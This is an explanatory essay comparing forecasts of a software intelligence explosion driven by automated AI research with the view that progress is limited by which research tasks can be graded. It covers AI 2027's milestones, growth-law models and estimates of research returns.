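# Automated AI research: fast intelligence explosion, or progress limited by what can be checked?

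## What are the two scenarios, and where do they disagree?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a policy essay from February 2026, reported that the major American laboratories had begun to automate large fractions of both. This work produces better AI systems, which can then take over more of it. People who study the field disagree about where this feedback leads.

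Suppose two laboratories have the same number of chips and the same automated coders, AI systems that write, run and debug experiments as well as the best human engineer and many times faster. In the first laboratory, the coders soon learn to choose experiments as well as run them. Each new system speeds up work on its successor, and within about a year the laboratory has AI that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task. In the second, writing code stops being a constraint within weeks, but the rest of the research process then limits progress. Experiments still occupy the chips for days, researchers still argue over which results to believe, and a model that scores better on every test is sometimes no more useful. This laboratory keeps improving its models for years, quickly by the standards of almost any other industry, but without runaway acceleration.

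The first laboratory goes through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come faster. This is a software intelligence explosion because the gains come from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. The second laboratory has grader-limited progress. A grader is anything that scores an output, such as a unit test or a human reviewer. In this scenario, AI improves quickly where good graders exist and slowly elsewhere, so the overall pace is limited by work that requires judgment and has no good grader.

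### From Good to AI 2027

The idea of an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old. Irving John Good, a British mathematician, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an explosion would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage and dates it to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

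Good's argument does not include a rate of improvement. A machine that can design its successor might need ten years to do it, and the next step might be harder. Later writers worked on the question of speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, described recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as what happens when an AI system redesigns its own cognitive algorithms. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world this way. Their collected exchange includes a chapter titled "AI Go Foom", and "foom" is still slang for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky later restated Good's claim as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more capability a system gains by applying its capability to its own design. Economists now express the same question in growth equations.

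These writers mostly had in mind a single program rewriting itself. Language models gave the loop a more bureaucratic form, with thousands of copies of one model working as a laboratory's staff. AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes that version in the most detail. Its authors predicted superhuman coding in 2027 and general superintelligence about a year later. (They have since replaced the model behind the first of those dates, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did.)

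### AI 2027's milestones

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement that covers the year after superhuman coding, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the path into four milestones. They give each milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, one week of work with AI achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. Their multiplier counts only software progress, with training compute held fixed.

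| Milestone | What the system can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work in AI research, faster and cheaply | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
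| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, at a level vastly above the best human | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, at a level vastly above the best human | 2,000 | none | April 2028 |

The definitions are demanding. For example, a company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

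The multipliers turn years of human work into months. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take unaided humans about four years. At a constant multiplier of 5, that becomes roughly ten months, and at 25, roughly two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier climb from 5 to 25 during this step and get a median of 0.3 years. The next two steps contain far more work, 19 years and then 95, but they take only about 0.3 and 0.16 years because the multiplier rises at least as fast as the work does. The explosion depends on the multiplier keeping up with the work in this way. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years of human work in the three steps would take more than two decades.

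Nobody could measure these multipliers, since the systems did not exist. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from coding that runs about 100 times faster and estimate how much this would speed up research as a whole, given that experiments still have to run and people still have to discuss them. They estimate that the coders would let a laboratory concentrate its chips on one project at a time (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute (1.2 to 2) and design richer experiments (1.1 to 1.5). After a small reduction because the coders are all copies of each other, they get 5.8 and settle on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They thought this was too high and instead used surveys of AI researchers, which pointed to about 25. They concede that the implausible result also casts some doubt on their estimate of 5 for the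 coder.

The forecast's speedups above 25 times depend on research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. A researcher with three promising small-scale results and enough compute for one large run uses taste to pick the one that will still work at scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was about 6 times, of which taste accounted for 3.25. The forecast puts a superintelligent researcher two median-to-best gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so the speedup rises from 25 to 250. The survey is small for a forecast that depends on it so heavily, and it covers only differences between humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that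 taste has no nearby limit, so they extend those differences well past the best human. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The first automated coders do not have this taste. In the median case, Kokotajlo and Lifland give them the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff, so elite human scientists still direct the work, each managing large teams of agents. The forecast of an explosion within a year requires the coders to reach the level of the best human within a few months.

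### How a model could acquire the missing skill

Laboratories teach models to code largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. With enough tasks, the model can become better than any human example in its data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the training environments to video games, which a model can play billions of times in search of points, and notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess this way in four hours. The method can only teach what the score captures, and the model gets very little practice if a score takes a month to arrive.

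A verifiable task is one whose result a grader can score cheaply, quickly and correctly. Verifiability is a matter of degree, and AI research includes tasks at both extremes. Speeding up chip-level code is easy to verify, because a program can check that the output has not changed and measure how long the code takes to run. Validation loss, a model's average error in predicting text that it did not train on, is also a grader, and it gives a number within minutes that nobody has to interpret. Finding a better way to train models is much harder to verify, because someone can check the result only after a large training run and months of use.

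Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this difficulty in their estimates. They expect AI to automate implementing experiments before choosing them, partly because code is easier to evaluate. They then consider how a superhuman coder might become a researcher. In 15% of cases, the first superhuman coder already has all the skills it needs. In 55%, it lacks training environments for the missing skills, and someone has to build them, with tasks such as replicating a paper, predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or naming the breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. In the remaining 30%, closing the gap is a scientific problem that needs new methods, perhaps because the difference between grading code and grading research is "deep and large".

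They admit that correct answers for such environments are hard to get. But they reply that training the coder would already have raised this problem, since no test fully measures whether code is clean, secure and does what the scientist wanted, and whatever solved it there might work again. They estimate that even the scientific case would take only 2 to 15 years of human work, because AI research overcame many similar barriers in the past decade. Once they divide that time by the multiplier, the lack of a grader for research taste delays progress by months, or at worst by a few years.

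The weak point is dividing by 5, because that multiplier is an average over all software research and comes mostly from fast coding and better use of chips. If inventing a way to train taste itself mostly requires taste, fast coders will speed it up by less than a factor of 5, and the four years in the table will shrink by much less.

### The slower scenario

Everyone discussed here expects AI to keep improving. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the Tülu 3 language models, expects AI to become central to its own development, but he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in a 2025 essay that they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with AI 2027. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*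 (2026), expects very rapid progress but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Lambert made his case within weeks of AI 2027, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Part of it concerns the curves that make progress look explosive, in which models score close to zero on a new benchmark and nearly solve it eighteen months later. According to Lambert, laboratories treat the popular benchmarks as training goals and pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to the test. Researchers master the domains they target one after another, each costing more than the last, so a steep curve mainly shows where a laboratory spent its effort.

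Lambert's main argument was that the parts of AI research that reduce to a number, such as lowering the loss, are not what holds progress back. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed every human at a game fully defined by its board and rules, but training a good language model is an open-ended job. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch. While working on Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small synthetic dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Nobody had been optimizing for that, and he calls it a lucky find. He argued that agents running rapid trial and error against a narrow score would make models a bit better, but would not have produced the decision to train GPT-3.

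He also looked at how companies use their chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs. He argued that if a little more research compute led to explosive progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority, but he saw the opposite trend. He also doubted that any company would give autonomous agents billions of dollars of compute. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a company that must earn revenue this year may underinvest even in research with enormous returns.

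A reader who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely replied to Lambert in the comments at Interconnects. He pointed out that AI 2027 already assumes automating implementation makes research "only" 5 times faster, and his own estimate was nearer to 3. The larger multipliers assume AI that beats humans at all of research, including messy data work and new paradigms. On this reading, the two sides differ mainly in their numbers. Lambert presumably expects a smaller speedup from fast coders and thinks unaided humans would need much longer to get from AI coder to AI researcher than the five years or so that AI 2027 allows. That is a fair account of the dispute, but it doesn't address Lambert's doubt that more training of the current kind would produce an AI researcher at all.

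One of his 2025 points has held up poorly. He repeated a question others were asking, why models that had memorized most of human knowledge had made no discoveries with it. By September 2026 Naam could point to OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. So training against a checkable result can lead to real discoveries. But this one came in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, and under the slower scenario we would expect discoveries there first.

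Lambert, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Naam expect slower progress for different reasons. Lambert points to frictions within the research process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, his 2026 restatement of the argument, lists automatable research that is too narrow, diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, and fights within companies over resources. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest steps come after the laboratory work is done. In a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electricity and that clinical trials of a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. He therefore takes seriously the possibility that a company achieves recursive self-improvement, but denies that it would put everyone out of work. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive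 at some point but doubts that its returns are large enough for an intelligence explosion. A single result could refute one of these arguments without refuting the others. If agents turned out to have excellent research taste, for example, Lambert's case would be much weaker, while Narayanan's would hardly change.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about the two scenarios tend to treat "AI will automate AI research" as one claim. It contains at least three.

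One disagreement is over how much of the research AI can do. Hyperdimensional argues that much of AI research is software engineering, which AI already does well. Narayanan points out that the phrase "AI that built its own successor" can describe very different things. At one end, a model proposes many small changes, a program tests them, and the laboratory keeps those that raise the score. He calls this glorified hyperparameter search (hyperparameters are the settings of a training run). At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community, which is hundreds of thousands of people. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had built its own successor in the first sense, while its audience thinks it means the second.

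Full automation does not settle whether the loop accelerates. If each improvement takes more research to find than the one before, a laboratory with no human researchers could still progress at a steady rate. As Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or the reverse. Partial automation does not settle it either. Kokotajlo and Lifland dispute the common argument that any task left to humans limits the overall speed. They reply that an AI that chose experiments twice as well would double the rate of progress even if each experiment took just as long to run. Their reply is sound, and it makes their forecast depend even more on research taste.

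Two scales are commonly used to test for acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. A model's time horizon, estimated by the evaluation organization METR, is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters who look at such evidence sometimes disagree less than you would expect from their labels. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and the more sceptical Ege Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

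The scenarios disagree about whether the resulting systems will be good at everything or only at tasks that somebody graded. Naam expects superintelligence in highly verifiable domains and says it already exists in games and the most formal parts of mathematics, but he does not think superhuman ability in mathematics brings superhuman judgment. AI 2027 depends on considerable transfer between domains. The last row of its table requires a system that excels at AI research to excel at every other cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this as a modest additional step, about half the size of the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, because they expect many of the skills to transfer.

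The answers can combine in ways that neither scenario describes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes, that AI research has "those same verifiable properties" as the mathematics at which AI now excels. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field soon after. If he is right about AI research and Naam is right about transfer, the loop would run on graded work alone and might well accelerate. It would produce systems that are extraordinary at building AI and at whatever else a grader can score, but they would not necessarily have good judgment about anything else.

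## When does self-improvement speed itself up?

Once AI systems do the research, each improvement makes them better at finding the next one, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time even if each improvement takes more work than the last.

### The growth law

AI Futures Project compares the two effects in its December 2025 model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The forecasters estimate when this will happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons and adjusting for changes in chips, staff and AI's own contribution. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model uses the same equations for all three stages.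 In it, faster coding matters less as the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments, and the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste.

The central equation is:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which a laboratory completes experiments. Throughput depends on coding and experiment compute. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

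Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of S, which equals research effort divided by S^β. With β = 1, a laboratory has to double its research effort every time S doubles to keep the same percentage growth. With β = 0.5, it needs about 41% more effort each time. The economist Charles Jones proposed a law of this kind in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds an exponent to research effort, since doubling the effort at one time may yield less than twice the progress.

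Now hold the number of chips fixed, and suppose coding is already so fast that more of it makes no difference. Throughput stops growing, so only taste can raise research effort. Taste does rise, because better software produces more capable models, and those models choose better experiments. If each doubling of S multiplies taste by 2^m, then taste grows as S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^m divided by S^β:

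growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

If m is larger than β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates without outside help. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. If m equals β, growth is exponential. If m is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table below sets β = 1 and measures time in units of the first doubling.

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Afterwards |
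|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 | All further doublings happen before time 7.7 |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 | Doublings continue at the same pace |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 | Doublings continue but keep getting longer |

With m = 1.2, doubling S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by this factor, even an endless series of them would take only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If the first one took three months, all ten would take about 17 months with m = 1.2 and about five years with m = 0.8. A modest change in one parameter therefore produces roughly the difference between the two scenarios. Only some of the model's parameters are based on data, and AI Futures Project describes the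 rest as intuitive guesses.

### Limits, new chips and training time

Software efficiency cannot keep doubling forever, because there is a best possible software for any fixed stock of chips. Research taste presumably has a limit too. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that the returns to research worsen as software approaches its limits, so progress in their model accelerates for a while and then levels off.

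Whether the result would count as an explosion depends on how far away the limits are. With m = 1.2, progress would peak at about 1.5 times its starting speed if there were room for only three doublings, and at 16 times if there were room for twenty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), see no good reason to expect the limits to lie just above the first AI that can do all of AI research. Humans are presumably only the first species intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. The first automated researchers will also probably train on orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood. The comparison with the brain is decent evidence that much better learning algorithms exist, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find, which is what β describes.

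With m = 0.8 and nothing coming in from outside, S grows roughly as the fifth power of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. But laboratories buy more chips every year. If those chips make throughput grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of S settles at that rate divided by (β − m). Here, software would improve five times as fast as throughput grows, whereas with no feedback (m = 0) it would improve only as fast as throughput. Using more chips for training adds to this, because the same software then produces a more capable model, which has better taste. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can therefore still greatly increase what a laboratory gets from new chips, and progress slows only when the growth in chips slows.

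This makes an observed speedup hard to interpret. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period up to October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that would speed up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. The condition for this is m > β.

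The growth law also assumes that taste improves the moment software does. In practice, a laboratory has to train a new model first. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* highlights this generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth can head toward infinity at a finite date only if the generation time quickly approaches zero, though it can still be faster than exponential otherwise. A laboratory that needs at least a month to train each new model gets at most twelve generations a year, however good its ideas are.

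Eth and Davidson think training could keep getting shorter. A laboratory that makes training 30 times more efficient could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent one. However, any efficiency used to shorten training is not available for better models, so m is correspondingly lower.

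In the AI Futures Model, m depends mostly on how quickly AI's taste improves with each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In the model, the best human researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and the scale extends well beyond the human range, as it does in the AI 2027 forecast. With the parameter values that Eli Lifland prefers, about 38% of simulations contain a taste-only singularity. In AI Futures Project's published results, those values give a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. Lifland raises these figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and partly because laboratories with abundant AI researchers could move to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo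 considers the model the best available but trusts its takeoff speeds less than its dates for automated coding.

### Forethought's estimate

Eth and Davidson ask what happens after AI has taken over all of the research. In their simplest example, a fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling is faster than the last, and however many follow, they all happen within eight months of the start. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than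 twice the work of the one before.

They express this with a parameter r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the notation of the growth law, r is 1/β, and progress accelerates when r is greater than 1. They say software has doubled when AI's total cognitive output has doubled, whether the laboratory is running more copies or better ones. Any improvement in the quality of the researchers therefore counts toward r, and m equals 1 by definition.

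People can estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and found a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson made a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while the programming workforce grew by about 7% a year.

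From there they rely on judgment. They think the estimates leave out gains from fine-tuning and from the software built around a model, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2. The estimates also leave out new capabilities, which might plausibly double r again. Their best guess is therefore roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers had growing computing power, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

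The final range is very wide. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about three and a half months. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and the first ten take about 85 years. Each adjustment is large enough to change the answer. If we halve the image-recognition estimate to account for fixed hardware and leave out the upward adjustments, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

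Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way. They also show that progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in slightly under a year, at a time when AI could already do the work of human researchers. They estimate that this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

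### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with current AI, when humans still do part of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of software efficiency on AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. This is the same condition as before, because the return to research corresponds to 1/β and the other two quantities together to m.

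They estimate the return to research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in staff and chips. All three have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same. With a return of 1, research effort has to double whenever software efficiency doubles, so each ECI point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

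There is almost no evidence on the remaining quantity, which is how much an ECI point actually adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation from two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not establish that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about 4 times as productive. If that is right, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9%. The loop would then have about 0.56 of the strength it needs, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

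They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Varying the inputs shows why:

- A METR survey of technical workers found a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Using this in place of 4, each point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 4 to 7 times stronger.

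- One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency improving 10 times a year instead of 3. This roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is less than the 9% they calculated.

- The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the condition depends on the most recent point. If research effort merely doubled over the whole period and all of that gain came in the last four points, each of those would have added about 17%.

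Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates that the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to run away, which would put the current product at about 0.1 to 0.2 if he measures strength in the same way. That is far below 0.56 but close to the result from METR's survey, so much of the gap between him and Cunningham and colleagues could come from how much one trusts Anthropic's staff to judge their own productivity. He thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough, because diminishing returns remain even if AI does all the research.

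Forethought and AI Futures Project could accept a product well below 1 today and still expect an explosion later, because they are asking about the loop once it no longer includes human researchers. While people do much of the work, a better model improves only part of the research effort. As AI takes over more of the work, the same gain in capability should raise total effort by more, so each ECI point should have a larger effect.

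Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for how far this would have to go. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, the effect of capability on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a parameter that compares better AI with more AI. They put the parameter at 0.15 to 0.3, based on studies they consider out of date. To reach the 15% threshold, laboratories would therefore have to spend between about half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers. There are no public figures for the current share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But experiments have been the larger expense, and by one estimate they took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If automated research needs as many large experiments as human research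 does, the loop will therefore probably stay below the threshold. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive.

### Is human research a fair guide?

Most of these estimates depend on data about past human research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill find suggestive but very uncertain evidence that r is above 1, and they criticize the data on both research inputs and outputs. Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to companies. Counting a company's own staff and chips leaves out what it learned from outside. For outputs, researchers usually have only an average growth rate and assume that progress was steady. Ho and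 Whitfill would prefer new experiments to more analysis of the same history.

Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives the exact return to research only if software grows at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for the past, but do not expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development. The method would therefore be less reliable during an intelligence explosion.

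A larger problem is that computing power grew throughout the period. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each increase in hardware scale let them try algorithms that nobody could have tried before. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which is less than half as fast when measured in doublings. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Past that point, even perfect automated researchers would need more chips to make the models more capable.

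Researchers may be able to work around fixed hardware. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. More efficient software also reduces the compute that every experiment needs. Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory with abundant AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. These are good reasons to think that software progress would continue on fixed chips, but they give weaker support to the assumption, built into the historical estimates of r, that it would continue at the old rate.

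AI agents that do research may also differ from the people in the data. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a thousand extra agents don't equal a thousand extra scientists, even if they complete as many tasks, because someone else still has to make the difficult improvements.

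*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by Naam, raises a related objection to adding more copies. In the experiments he reviews, running many agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Models of an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains. The objection matters for Forethought's simplest example, where twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. It also matters for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, where AI research labour rises in proportion to the level of software, although r includes a penalty for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If that penalty is based on human teams and AI copies duplicate more work than humans do, r is too high. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like, and the agents he discusses are copies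 of today's models. The objection applies less to AI Futures Project's fastest takeoffs because they come from better researchers rather than more of them.

So human research provides some evidence about β, at least for periods when computing power is growing. It provides almost none about m, because human researchers did not become more intelligent each time they published a better algorithm. Forethought sets m to 1 by definition, AI Futures Project extrapolates it from differences between human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues infer it from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. A better estimate will require testing successive AI models on the same research.

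## Which parts of AI research can be checked, and which need judgment?

Comparing successive AI models on the same research requires a way to score their work. Some parts of a research project are easy to score, but nobody has a good method for scoring others.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a new optimizer would make training cheaper. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data, and most laboratories have used one called AdamW for years. The researcher trains small models with each optimizer and compares the results. If the new one does better, the laboratory has to decide whether it would also do better on a model hundreds of times larger. After training the larger model, the laboratory has to decide whether that model is good enough to release.

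A grader could score something at every stage of this project. The times and costs below are rough, since they differ between laboratories.

| Stage | What a grader could score | Time until the score arrives | Cost of the score | How well it tracks the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Expert ratings, or what the finished project achieved | Hours for ratings, months or years for the outcome | Low for ratings, a whole project for the outcome | Ratings poorly; the outcome better, though luck plays a part |
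| Forming a hypothesis | Whether an experiment confirms it | Hours to weeks | At least one experiment | Well for truth, poorly for importance |
| Designing the experiment | A checklist, such as fair baselines and enough repeat runs | Minutes | Low | Partly, since a checklist covers only known mistakes |
| Writing the code | Tests, or agreement with a reference program | Seconds to minutes | Very low | Well for explicit errors, less well for silent ones and for code quality |
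| Running it | Whether the job finishes and how fully it uses the chips | Minutes to hours | Low, on top of the run itself | Well |
| Interpreting the result | Agreement with experts, or whether a follow-up experiment comes out as predicted | Days to weeks | Expert time or more experiments | Moderately |
| Deciding whether it will hold at larger scale | Validation loss at several small sizes, or at full size | Days for small sizes, weeks or months for full size | Modest for small sizes, very high for full size | Small sizes uncertainly; full size well |
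| Deciding whether the final model is good | Benchmarks, audits and what users do with it | Hours for benchmarks, months for use | Low for benchmarks, high for human review | Partly, and nobody has a complete measure |

Benchmarks of AI research mostly test the stages that can be scored quickly and with few resources. For example, RE-Bench, the subject of *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, has seven tasks. In each, a person or an AI agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six GPUs and a way to score progress. The goal is a shorter running time, a lower loss or a higher win rate, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*. The problem and the definition of success are chosen before the work starts.

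### Four reasons why checking is hard

A task can be hard to check because the answer arrives late, checking takes a lot of resources, the measurement is noisy, or no agreed measure exists. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a grader can check many solutions at once, the score closely follows quality, and the score can rank solutions by how good they are.

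Wei gives the example of a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. A research direction can also take a long time to judge. More chips speed up the experiments, but it still takes time to see whether other people build on a result or abandon it.

Researchers can find a model's best settings by training it many times, but *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that this often becomes prohibitively expensive as models grow. Developers can instead tune a small model and try to work out the large model's settings from it. Reusing the small model's settings unchanged doesn't guarantee a better large model, but rules for adjusting them help.

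Even cheap measurements are noisy. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses, and two reviewers can disagree about the same code. A laboratory can repeat a cheap measurement and average the results. But it can afford only one full-scale training run, so it can't easily tell how much of the result was luck.

When there is no agreed measure, spending more money or repeating the experiment doesn't help. Two people who want different things from a model may still disagree after seeing all the data.

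### A kernel, a training gain and a model's character

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs directly on the chip, and making one faster involves almost none of these difficulties. A grader can time the kernel thousands of times within minutes, and everyone agrees that faster is better as long as the outputs match.

Deciding whether a training gain will survive at full scale is much harder. Validation loss is precise and easy to compute, but a small model's loss measures the gain only at small scale.

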